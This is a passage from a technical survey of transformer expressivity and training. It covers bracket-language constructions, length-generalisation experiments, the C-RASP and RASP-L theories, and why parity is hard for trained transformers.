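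In the second layer, each combination of type and depth has a direction of its own. An opening bracket adds the vector for its type and depth, and its partner subtracts the same vector. The closing bracket can do this because it lowers the depth by exactly one, so its own depth reveals where its partner was. For "([](" with D = 2, the contributions are:

| Position | Symbol | "(" at depth 1 | "(" at depth 2 | "[" at depth 1 | "[" at depth 2 |
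|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | [ | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | ] | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | ( | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The square brackets have cancelled, so the sum contains only the stack: "(" at depth 1 and "(" at depth 2. Uniform attention divides the sum by five, counting the start symbol, which leaves 0.2 in the first two coordinates. Normalisation raises both to 0.71. The MLP receives the current depth, 2, through the residual connection and reads the entry for that depth, which is "(". The only legal next symbol is ")", because the depth has reached its limit. If that symbol follows, it cancels the entry for depth 2, and the MLP reads the entry for depth 1 instead.

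When d brackets are open, each open bracket's entry is 1/√d after normalisation, however many matched pairs the string contains. With a maximum depth of D = 10, each entry is at least 0.316. Like the counting network, this network avoids Hahn's bound because its normalisation constant is zero.

Uniform attention is only one of many patterns that work. If every closing bracket gets twice as much weight and subtracts a vector half as long, the sum is the same. The weights of opening brackets can also vary with their type, their depth and the position attending to them, as long as the weight of each matching closing bracket varies in proportion, because the MLP only needs to detect which entries are positive. A network that works perfectly can therefore have an attention pattern that looks almost random, and the patterns Wen and colleagues found in trained models varied widely. When they fixed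 the attention to be uniform and trained everything else, the models reached over 99% accuracy on the training distribution.

### Cancelling compared with retrieving

| | Matching depths | Cancelling with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention | almost all on the last unclosed bracket | equal on all visible positions |
| Information retrieved | type of one bracket | types and depths of all open brackets |
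| Part that picks the answer | attention | MLP |
| Numbers stored per position | order log k | order kD |
| Attention scores | must grow with string length | always zero |

The cancelling network needs less from attention but much more width. For Dyck-(20, 10), it needs 200 directions, whereas five bits can encode one of 20 types. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) proved that this kind of extra width can be very large on other tasks. For a family of lookup tasks of size m, a single softmax head needs a width of order m, while a network with uniform attention needs a width that grows almost like 2^m.

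Bounded brackets avoid such an explosion because there are only kD combinations of type and depth to distinguish. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that C-RASP programs can recognise every Dyck-(k, D) by counting alone. Counting is probably enough because, for each type and depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of their closing partners is 1 if such a bracket is open and 0 otherwise, as in the table for "([](". Without a depth limit, the number of combinations is infinite, and C-RASP cannot recognise Dyck-2.

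The two networks would also behave differently if an experimenter hid the "[" at position 2 of "([](" from the second layer. The depth-matching network would still attend to the last "(" and predict correctly. In the cancelling network, the "]" would subtract a vector that no bracket had added, leaving −1 in a coordinate where the matched pair should contribute zero. That error might not change this prediction.

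The balance theorem does not strictly apply to the depth-matching network, which passes positions to its second layer and so has no minimal first layer. Wen and colleagues argue that assuming a minimal first layer does not weaken their conclusions, because dropping the assumption can only add solutions. Their argument holds for the claim that many different solutions exist, but it does not show that networks without a minimal first layer must satisfy the balance condition.

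### A single weight matrix does not identify the function

Wen and colleagues proved that a single weight matrix, viewed on its own, can reveal as little as attention patterns do. Their theorem concerns any transformer of L layers and a wider one of 4L layers whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. With high probability, setting some of the larger network's weights to zero makes it approximate the smaller one as closely as desired. The width needed depends on the desired accuracy only through a logarithm.

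The argument builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small networks that work well. Suppose a weight in the target network is 0.37 and the random numbers available are 0.82, −0.45, 0.29, −0.73 and 0.07. The first two add up to 0.37, so the rest can be deleted. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so a few more allow a much closer approximation. Deleting weights this way throughout the network turns every two random layers into one layer of the target.

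That uses 2L layers. Pruning makes the other 2L layers pass their input on unchanged, and these idle layers can be anywhere in the network. Given any one weight matrix and two target transformers that do completely different things, a researcher can prune the large network to imitate either target while keeping the chosen matrix in an idle layer. The matrix then has the same entries in both pruned networks, so inspecting it cannot reveal which function the network computes.

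The theorem covers only one matrix at a time. All the matrices together do determine the function, and even an attention score depends on two of them, W_Q and W_K. To make the proof work, Wen and colleagues also added an optional path around each normalisation step. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that misleading networks exist. Gradient descent does not produce networks by deleting weights from a random one, so it might rarely or never leave a matrix idle in this way. Wen and colleagues say their results concern which solutions exist, and they leave open which ones training tends to find.

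Altabaa and colleagues give a practical reason to distinguish the two. They tested seven theories of transformers against experiments on a range of tasks and found that predictions that a task is hard were correct much more often than predictions that it is easy. Many of the "easy" predictions rest on hand-built constructions. Even a correct "hard" prediction can have the wrong explanation, since a model may fail because of its training before the theoretical limit matters.

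A network's behaviour identifies the function it computes much better than a single matrix does. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed precision agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings. Fixed precision lets a finite automaton track whether the two models still agree, and strings up to that length are enough to reach all of its states. But this agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same mechanism, since one can match depths and the other cancel pairs while both make the same predictions.

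### Testing the balance condition with a penalty

Wen and colleagues also tested whether more balanced networks handle long strings better. They trained models with a minimal first layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols, then measured how accurately the models predicted closing brackets in prefixes of 400 to 500 symbols. For each model they calculated the balance violation, which is the average of ‖S‖ divided by P_signal over the different types and depths.

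Some of the models were trained with an additional loss term, called contrastive in the paper. It penalises any change in the model's predictions for a string's original symbols when a block of one to four nested pairs is added in front of the string. For example, the model should predict the same thing after "([]" as after "[()]([]", because the added "[()]" is already complete.

Models trained the standard way had high balance violations, and those with higher violations tended to be less accurate on the long strings. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy. A likely reason is that it directly rewards ignoring matched pairs, and long strings contain many of them. Longer training inputs are unlikely to explain the improvement, since the block adds at most eight symbols and the test strings are more than ten times as long as the longest combined input.

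The experiment therefore supports the balance condition as a guide to better training. It also suggests that gradient descent does not reach a balanced solution by itself from short strings, even when the first layer already supplies type and depth. But networks that violate the condition less do not always generalise better. In a repeat of the experiment with prefixes in place of complete strings, the penalty again reduced the violation and improved accuracy on long inputs, but the violation no longer correlated with accuracy.

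## Training on bracket strings and testing on longer ones

Wen and colleagues' penalty improved accuracy on strings more than ten times as long as the training ones, so ordinary training had produced models that performed worse than a hand-built network can. The size of this gap varies across other experiments. Two-layer models stayed almost perfect at twice the training length in one experiment, while 134 of 135 runs failed at eight times the training length in another.

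### Dyck-(8, 10) at twice the training length

In 2021, Yao and colleagues trained transformers on two million symbols of Dyck-(8, 10), in strings of up to 700 symbols, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. The depth limit was ten in both sets. The models had between one and ten layers, with one attention head per layer and a vector of 30 numbers for each position. Adding heads or using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the results worse.

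The score covered only the places where the next symbol was a closing bracket. The model got a point if it gave the correct type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets. This measure is fairly generous because, if opening and closing are equally likely, about half of all closing brackets directly follow their partners, and for those the model only has to look at the previous symbol. A score of 94% could therefore mean about 88% on the other half. However, Yao and colleagues report similar findings when every distance between partners counts equally.

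The experiments compared three positional encodings: the original sines and cosines, a learned vector for each position, and the single number i/6000 for position i. With at least two layers, all three gave near-perfect accuracy on strings of up to 700 symbols. Even with ten layers, only the models using i/6000 stayed near-perfect on the longer strings.

The wider experiment covered 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. Deeper languages had longer strings, so that the samples would reach every depth:

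| Depth limit | Training lengths | Test lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–84 | 85–168 |
| 5 | 1–180 | 181–360 |
| 10 | 1–700 | 701–1,400 |
| 15 | 1–1,620 | 1,621–3,240 |

In every language, two-layer transformers with the single-number encoding scored above 99.9% on new strings of the training lengths and above 94% on the longer ones. These figures come from the best of several settings for each language. Five-layer models did about as well.

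Yao and colleagues also tested their prediction that a recurrent network's memory must grow with nesting depth, using the LSTM, a common recurrent network. On the long Dyck-(8, 10) strings, the transformer needed 20 numbers per position to pass 90%, while the LSTM needed a state of 40 numbers. With a state of at most 50 numbers, the LSTM stayed below 80% on the three languages that combined many bracket types with deep nesting, which fits the prediction.

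### Why a single number carried over

The depth-matching network uses the term j/n to pick the latest of several opening brackets at the right depth, so its positional encoding must make it easy to tell which of two positions comes later.

When position i is encoded as the single number i/6000, the difference between two positions depends only on how far apart they are. Positions 598 and 600 differ by 2/6000, and so do positions 1,198 and 1,200. An attention head that has learned to give more weight to larger numbers will therefore keep favoring later positions, even though the numbers rise from at most 0.12 in training to 0.23 in the test. Learned position vectors lack this regularity, because training never adjusts the vectors for positions after 700. Sine and cosine encodings are defined at those positions, but the model has not been trained on those combinations of values.

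Yao and colleagues chose their encoding on the basis of the construction, and it worked, which is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards. But their comparison changed both the encoding and the way it was combined with the symbol's embedding. The single number had a coordinate of its own, while the other encodings were vectors added to the embedding, where they could interfere with it. The single number is also not necessary, since the models that Hayakawa and Sato trained without any positional encoding performed well on somewhat longer strings too.

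The advantage did not extend to English. When Yao and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles, the single-number version ended with a validation loss of 1.55, compared with 1.31 for learned vectors.

### The short-program conjecture

Brackets are one of many tasks on which some transformers cope with longer inputs and others do not. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed a general rule in 2023. It says that a transformer trained to near-optimal performance is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

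- a single transformer can solve the task at every length;
- a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, describes that solution;
- the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent but would struggle to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot divide a position by two. A network could memorize the results of that division for positions 1 to 20, but they would not help it at position 50.

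The experiments covered seven tasks, none involving brackets. Four had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Models generalised well on all four. Those trained to count on sequences of at least 60 symbols were nearly perfect up to 150. Varying the training lengths also mattered, and models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. Models failed on the other three tasks, which had no simple program: parity, addition, and copying a string with repeated symbols.

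The more convincing test changed a task so that a shorter program would solve it. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end. When the answer is written backwards, each digit needs only the carry from the digit before it. With this change, and with labels to help line up the digits, models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could in most runs add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. The same labels did not help on those cases when the answer was written forwards.

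The conjecture was unproven, though, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so failing to find a short program did not show that none existed.

### A proof for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the conjecture into a theorem, using C-RASP, the language in which information moves between positions only by counting. They replaced gradient descent with an idealised learner, which does the following for each maximum input length n:

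1. It considers every transformer with room for n symbols whose internal calculations do not depend on where in that space the input starts.
2. It keeps those that give exactly the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols.
3. From these, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible value.

Complexity is a sum that counts layers, attention heads and bits of precision, and adds penalties for large weights and for attention based purely on the distance between positions. It has no term for the width of the network.

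According to the theorem, if one fixed algorithm of a certain kind solves the task at every length, the learner always generalises once n exceeds some threshold N₀. The network it picks is then correct up to length n, although the learner has checked it only up to n/2.

The proof uses the fact that an algorithm correct at all lengths has a fixed complexity, so the learner never needs to pick a much more complex one. This leaves finitely many candidate algorithms, although infinitely many networks implement them. Each wrong algorithm first fails at some length, and the learner rejects it when n/2 reaches that length. Once n/2 has reached the largest of these lengths, every remaining candidate is correct at all lengths.

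Every C-RASP program describes an algorithm of the required kind. Huang and colleagues use this to prove the guarantee for Dyck-1, even without positional encodings. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson later proved that C-RASP can recognise every Dyck-(k, D), which extends the guarantee to several bracket types with limited nesting, but not to Dyck-2 with unlimited nesting.

Being able to build a transformer for each string length does not mean that one trained on short strings will work on longer ones. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives the example of copying. For any fixed length, some transformer can copy strings of that length, but the network has to change as the strings get longer, so training on short strings is unlikely to produce one that copies long ones.

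The idealised learner is given every input up to length n/2, which is over two quadrillion strings for two symbols and n = 100, and it finds a nearly optimal network each time. Real training uses only a sample of these inputs, and gradient descent can get stuck at a worse network. The theorem gives no value for N₀. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, and that the bound is exponential for a fixed-precision version. The same paper still calls C-RASP the most predictive framework of its kind. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, whose guarantees depend on a similar idealised learner.

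Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training models with ordinary gradient descent on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then measuring generalisation on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 had C-RASP programs, and models generalised on all 13. These included Dyck-(1, D) with depth limits of 2, 3, 4 and 12, where one layer was enough, with or without positional encodings. The hand-built network for predicting one bracket type also needs only one layer.

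One of the failed tasks seems much easier than brackets. The model has to check whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", as in "abaabeee". This requires finding the last symbol of a certain kind, which C-RASP cannot do by counting.

These results show how well training can work under good conditions more than how well it usually works. For each task, Huang and colleagues chose the model size that did best on inputs of 51 to 100 symbols, and for most tasks they averaged only the runs that were perfect on the training lengths.

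### Seven theories and four kinds of bracket task

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They worked out which tasks each theory classes as easy or hard, supplying new proofs where necessary, and then trained models to check. Six of the theories make predictions about brackets:

| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Dyck-(k, D) | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 |
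|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | hard attention to earlier positions | easy | hard | hard |
| AC⁰ | shallow logic circuits | easy | hard | hard |
| TC⁰ | shallow circuits that can also count | easy | easy | easy |
| C-RASP | programs that count earlier symbols | easy | easy | hard |
| MPC | many machines exchanging messages | easy | easy | easy |
| BAPO | a narrow channel from earlier to later text | easy | hard | hard |

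The seventh, sensitivity, concerns how often changing one input bit changes the answer, and does not apply to these tasks.

At every position, the model had to predict all the symbols that could legally come next. A string counted as correct only if the model got every position right, and a model counted as solving a length if it got at least 90% of the strings right. Lengths are given in pairs, so 64 pairs means 128 brackets.

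The first experiment trained and tested four-layer models on strings of the same length, from 8 to 256 pairs. With either one or two bracket types, the models solved every length when depth was limited to four, but only lengths up to 64 pairs when depth was unlimited. Without a depth limit, longer strings are also deeper. The maximum depth of a random string averages about 13 at 64 pairs and 27 at 256, so the failure may have as much to do with depth as with length.

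In the second experiment, the models trained on strings of 8 to 32 pairs. To pass, they had to solve every tested length up to 256. Altabaa and colleagues tried three model sizes with nine positional encodings, and trained each combination from five random starting points. No model passed on Dyck-1 or Dyck-2 with a depth limit of four, or on Dyck-2 with no depth limit. On Dyck-1 with no depth limit, one run out of 135 passed. That model had four layers, a start symbol and no positional encoding.

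The only success came on the task with unlimited depth, where a model has far fewer chances to make a mistake. With one bracket type, the answer changes only at depth zero, where the string may end, and at the depth limit, where no new bracket may open. A random string of 256 pairs with unlimited depth returns to zero only about three times, including at the end. With a limit of four, roughly 85 of the 512 positions are at depth zero or four.

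Unlimited Dyck-1 is so repetitive that a model can get about a quarter of the long strings right by always answering that the depth is above zero until the end. The models that failed at 128 pairs or more in the first experiment did hardly better than this, scoring between 20% and 33%.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Yao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
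|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket languages | Dyck-(k, D), up to 128 types | Dyck-(1, D) | Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, with and without a limit |
| Longest training string | 700 symbols for D = 10 | 50 symbols | 64 brackets |
| Longest test string | 2 times as long | 3 times as long | 8 times as long |
| Training data | 2 million symbols | up to 1.9 million new strings | 8,192 strings |
| Encoding | single number, sines or learned | learned or none | nine types, but no single number |
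| Output | probability of next symbol | set of legal symbols | set of legal symbols |
| Unit of scoring | closing bracket | whole string | whole string |

The scoring alone could account for much of the disagreement. A model that gets 99.9% of closing brackets right, with independent errors, would get all 500 in a 1,000-symbol string right only 61% of the time. At 94% per bracket, it would almost never do so. In the newer test, a model needs to be right at about 99.98% of positions to solve strings of 256 pairs, so the models from 2021 might well have failed that test too.

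Test length is another likely reason. Huang and colleagues tested on strings of at most 75 pairs, so a model could pass their test and still fail long before 256. Training length may also matter. If real training has a threshold like N₀, strings of 700 symbols could be above it and strings of 64 below.

The choice of encoding is a weaker explanation. ALiBi, one of the nine encodings, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two positions. For a given attending position, this favours later positions by an amount that rises steadily with j, as the construction's term j/n does. Yet no model with ALiBi passed the bounded tasks. None of these experiments changed only one factor between the successful and unsuccessful setups, so they don't show which difference matters most.

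The output format also affected results for large language models. Altabaa and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5, to list the legal next symbols after every prefix. None solved the bracket tasks at 128 pairs without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks but still failed the bracket ones. The paper attributes this to the long and unusual answer format.

### "Hard" predictions and "easy" predictions

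The comparison covered 19 tasks in all, from finding the most common bit to tracing paths in graphs. Adding up the results for the seven theories shows how much more reliable the "hard" predictions were:

| Test | Correct "hard" predictions | Correct "easy" predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as in training | 34 of 40 (85%) | 47 of 83 (57%) |
| Longer than in training | 27 of 34 (79%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |

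Some of this gap comes from the choice of tasks. Models failed on 11 of the 19 tasks in the first test and 10 of the 16 in the second, so predicting "hard" for every task would have been right about 60% of the time. The actual "hard" predictions were right clearly more often than that.

Bounded brackets show how an "easy" prediction based on a hand-built construction can fail. All six applicable theories predict that they are easy, and several constructions solve them, but no trained model kept its accuracy at 256 pairs. Altabaa and colleagues add that some "easy" predictions, such as those from TC⁰, mean only that the theory does not prove the task impossible.

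One of the graph tasks shows that a theory can correctly predict that a task will be hard but miss the real obstacle. Small transformers could not learn to say whether a given connection appeared in a list of a graph's connections, a task that is hard according to both C-RASP and the star-free theory. They mostly succeeded when the question came before the list and training gave them a correct answer for every item. The network could evidently represent a solution, but the original training signal was too weak for it to learn one.

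Predictions based on C-RASP were the most accurate overall, with 16 of 19 correct at the training length and 13 of 16 on longer inputs. One of the wrong predictions is directly relevant to brackets. It concerned the task of finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and reporting what came after it. This was predicted to be hard because C-RASP programs cannot retrieve a symbol from a position that depends on the input's content. But models generalised to inputs of 256 symbols in 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding, so trained transformers can learn to retrieve as well as to count.

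### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

The short-program conjecture concerns only which tasks models will learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* calls it "phenomenological" and does not claim that trained weights resemble those compiled from the program. The theorem for the idealised learner also guarantees only correct outputs, because a counting program exists, and the learner may pick any simple enough network that gives the same outputs.

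For bounded brackets, two incompatible explanations predict that a model will do well on longer strings, so a model that does well fits either one. The first, the C-RASP guarantee, relies on counting. The second, the single-number encoding, comes from the depth-matching network, which retrieves the last unclosed bracket. That network is not available to the idealised learner, because the term j/n makes the attention scores depend on where the input starts.

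The one run that passed on unlimited Dyck-1 is no easier to interpret, because its setup fits more than one method. Altabaa and colleagues point out that it had a start symbol and no positional encoding, which suits the counting program. Hayakawa and Sato's generator, which retrieves a bracket by matching depths, also uses only a start symbol and a causal mask.

A network that retrieves and one that cancels may even make similar mistakes, because extra matched pairs can disturb both. The accuracy of either could therefore fall on longer strings. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see where the model's attention goes, then block it and check what happens.

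## Parity: a construction exists, but training does not find it

On bracket strings, trained models sometimes match a hand-built network and sometimes do worse. The mismatch is clearer for PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, which contains 10110 but not 10010. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that recognises PARITY at every length, but they could not train one of the same shape to do so. They also studied FIRST, the set of bit strings whose first symbol is a 1. Transformers learn FIRST easily, but often only for strings about as long as the ones they trained on.

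### The parity network on five symbols

The network treats the number of 1s as a position in the string. If a string contains three 1s, the first layer marks position 3, and the second layer checks whether that position is odd.

An extra symbol, CLS, stands at position 0 and delivers the verdict, so a string of five symbols has n = 6 positions. There is no causal mask, and each position sees the whole string. The positional encoding supplies i/n and a sign, +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. Write k for the number of 1s. For 10110, where k = 3, the network computes:

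| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | CLS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| k/n, from first-layer attention | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marker, from first-layer MLP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the "odd" head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Weight in the "even" head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

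The first layer's attention is uniform, so it delivers k/n, along with 1/n from the single CLS symbol. The MLP combines these with i/n in three ReLU units:

marker(i) = [ max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ] / n

This equals 1/n at i = k and zero at every other position.

In the second layer, CLS attends to the markers through two heads. One gives odd positions an attention score of c and even positions −c. The other reverses these scores and negates its output. Any positive c works, and the table uses c = 1. The marker is on an odd position, so the first head outputs about 0.049 and the second about −0.007. Their sum, 0.042, is positive, so the network accepts. Changing the middle 1 to a 0 moves the marker to position 2 and changes the sum to −0.042.

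The network correctly classified every string Chiang and Cholak tested, up to a length of 1,000 symbols. Its confidence is low even on short strings, and it gives the five-symbol string 10110 a 51% chance of belonging to the language. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later three-layer construction that handles strings without any 1s as a special case.

### Training the same architecture

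Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encoding, but with wider vectors. None learned PARITY, and changing the settings did not help. Recurrent networks, by contrast, learn PARITY easily and generalize to longer strings. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a simple feedforward network to compute parity for strings of one fixed length.

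To see why training might miss their solution, Chiang and Cholak varied the one weight that feeds the 1s into the average k/n. The loss is zero at the weight's correct value, 1, but oscillates rapidly on either side.

The loss oscillates because the MLP marks position pk instead of k when the weight is p. A random string of 1,000 bits has about 500 ones. With k = 500, setting p to 1.001 splits the marker evenly between positions 500 and 501, and the two heads cancel. At p = 1.002 the marker is on position 501, and the answer is wrong. An error of 0.2% in one weight reduces the network's accuracy from perfect to almost zero. Between p = 0.9 and p = 1 the loss rises and falls about 25 times, so gradient descent on this weight would settle in the nearest dip.

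### FIRST and diluted attention

The hand-built network for FIRST has a positional encoding that flags position 1. Its first MLP computes whether a symbol is both a 1 and in position 1, and CLS then attends mostly to position 1. Other positions receive some attention, but their values are zero, so they add nothing to the result.

A trained network is unlikely to have exact zeros, because its embeddings start from random numbers and the residual connection carries them upwards. Chiang and Cholak therefore considered a flawed one-layer version in which every position contributes. The first symbol has weight exp(c) and every other position has weight 1. With exp(c) = 20, the first symbol can outweigh 19 others, but in a string of 100 symbols that starts with a 1 and continues with zeros, the 99 zeros outweigh the 1.

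Training on short strings does not push c any higher, and the experiments are consistent with this explanation. Models trained on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, and even those trained on strings of about 300 were not perfect.

This analysis is why they scale attention scores by log n, which gives the first symbol a weight of n^c before normalization, enough at every length once c reaches 1. With this change, models at every training length tested became perfect on strings of 1,000 symbols. The scaling also helped English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences had more, raising the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and testing used the same mix of lengths. So although training does not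 reproduce the FIRST construction, working out which of its features training would break led to a better architecture.

### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that every transformer computing parity on long strings has a weakness similar to the oscillating loss seen in one particular parity network. Other designs may therefore be no easier for training to find.

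Their argument uses the sensitivity of a function on a string, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ_x (number of positions i where flipping bit i changes f(x))

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so the average number of single-bit flips that change the answer is n, the length of the string. For FIRST, only flipping the first bit changes the answer, so the average is 1.

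MAJORITY, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, lies in between. With five bits, flipping a bit can change the answer only if the string has two or three 1s. Of the 32 possible strings, 20 meet this condition, and each has three flips that change the answer, so the average is 60/32, or 1.875 per string. For long strings, this average grows like √n.

| Length | PARITY | MAJORITY | FIRST |
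|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | 79.8 | 1 |

### Why sensitive functions sit in sharp minima

A transformer can escape Hahn's 1/n bound on the influence of one symbol if layer normalisation amplifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin multiply the largest such amplification in each layer to get a quantity they call the blowup, and prove that

C · (average of blowup²) ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n.

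Here H is the number of heads, and C depends on the architecture and increases with the size of the weights. The right-hand side grows roughly like √n for parity, so longer strings need larger weights or more amplification. It does not grow for MAJORITY or FIRST.

Strong amplification is fragile because it depends on a near-perfect cancellation. If a vector's entries differ by only 0.0001, normalisation enlarges those differences ten-thousandfold. A small change to the weights that adds differences of 0.01 would reduce the amplification to about a hundredfold, and the network would lose most of its sensitivity.

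Hahn and Rofin measure this with sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights move a small distance in a random direction. They prove that for a network with outputs of +1 and −1, however small the movement, sharpness on long enough strings is at least about as_n(f)/n, with a correction term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY the bound is 0.08 at length 101 and 0.008 at length 10,001, and it tends to zero as the length grows.

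A minimum of the loss is sharp if the loss rises steeply around it. Weights that compute parity on long strings must lie in a very sharp minimum, surrounded by weights that compute a function much less sensitive to its input. Gradient descent tends to end in flatter regions, and even a run that ended close to the parity weights would fail on long enough strings. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this sharpness to the oscillation above. If a network stores the odd-or-even rule in its MLP, the MLP must represent a zigzag function, which makes the loss more sharply curved.

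Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the other functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. They measured sharpness only in runs that had learned the function, so some models did fit parity. In the 39 successful runs they followed at 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as sharpness jumped.

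The obstacle disappears if the model is allowed to write down intermediate results. It outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. With these intermediate steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes the shape of the loss in the limit of long strings. It does not describe the individual steps of gradient descent, and it covers only transformers that have no causal mask and give a single answer.

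### Random weights and strings of zero sensitivity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at where training begins. They counted strings of zero sensitivity, where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. MAJORITY has a huge number of these strings, since one flip cannot overturn a clear majority, while PARITY and FIRST have none.

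Their theorem concerns a transformer with L layers, vectors of D coordinates and randomly drawn weights. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large N, it has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of length N with zero sensitivity. With four layers and 129 coordinates, that is N¹¹. The weights that compute parity at every length therefore have zero volume in the space of all weights, and a random starting point almost surely misses them. The theorem requires a fixed margin between "yes" and "no", and sets the normalisation constant to zero. With a positive constant, any fixed transformer eventually gives the same answer to all long strings.

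The zero-volume result applies equally to FIRST and PARITY. Yet in the experiments on 100-bit strings, every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed. Zero volume therefore does not predict what training achieves at ordinary lengths. It also describes only the starting weights, which training changes. Kövér and colleagues argue that the initial bias constrains the outcome. They cite theorems that link the volume of good solutions to generalisation, but those theorems concern randomly sampled networks that fit the data.

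### Failing on the training data

Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parity, and the networks failed to fit even their training examples, which is a more basic failure than learning a wrong rule that fits those examples but fails on new ones. The training set had 65,536 examples of eight bits each, and accuracy on it was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five random starts. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so memorising the answers would have been enough to fit the training set.

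A lack of expressive power cannot explain this failure. For eight bits, one layer of uniform attention can compute k/8, where k is the number of ones, and an MLP then only has to map nine values to "odd" or "even". Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation and that sensitivity comes closest to explaining it. Three expressivity theories, including the one based on C-RASP, also predict that parity is hard, but for reasons that do not apply to strings this short.

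Even so, Hahn and Rofin's theorem holds in the limit of long strings, and eight bits is far from that limit. Their models fitted parity at up to 30 bits, so training can evidently find it at short lengths in some setups. The architectures also differed. Hahn and Rofin's models had no causal mask and learned a vector for each position, while the four-layer models had a causal mask and rotary encodings, which represent relative distance. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

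### Predicting which constructions training can find

Two papers from 2026 try to move from showing that a network exists to showing that training will find it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) derives a bound on the number of training examples needed from a C-RASP program.

They start from a small hand-built transformer that runs the program, and a larger one that has to learn the task. The larger network behaves exactly like the small one if M of its weights take particular values, which copy the small network and switch off anything that interferes. If each weight has Q possible values, a random network meets these conditions with probability at least Q^(−M). The number of examples needed for an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is then at most

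( M log Q + 3 log(2/δ) ) / ε.

For Dyck-1, M grows with the number of layers times the width. Counting every weight in the larger network would give the number of layers times the square of the width. The bound assumes a single attention head and weights from a finite list. It also assumes that test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, so it does not cover length generalisation. The paper reports no experiments.

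The most important assumption is that the learner draws complete sets of random weights until one fits all the examples. With M = 1,000 and Q = 16, each draw is guaranteed only a one in 16^1,000 chance of success. The bound therefore limits the number of examples needed, but not the time it takes to find a solution. The same reasoning would apply to a small parity network for eight-bit strings, yet gradient descent failed to find one with 65,536 examples.

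*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) analyses gradient descent itself, on a much simpler task. The model must decide whether a string contains a certain symbol s, and must learn from labelled examples which symbol that is. The language is star-free, like bracket languages with limited depth, but recognising it doesn't require counting or tracking the order of symbols.

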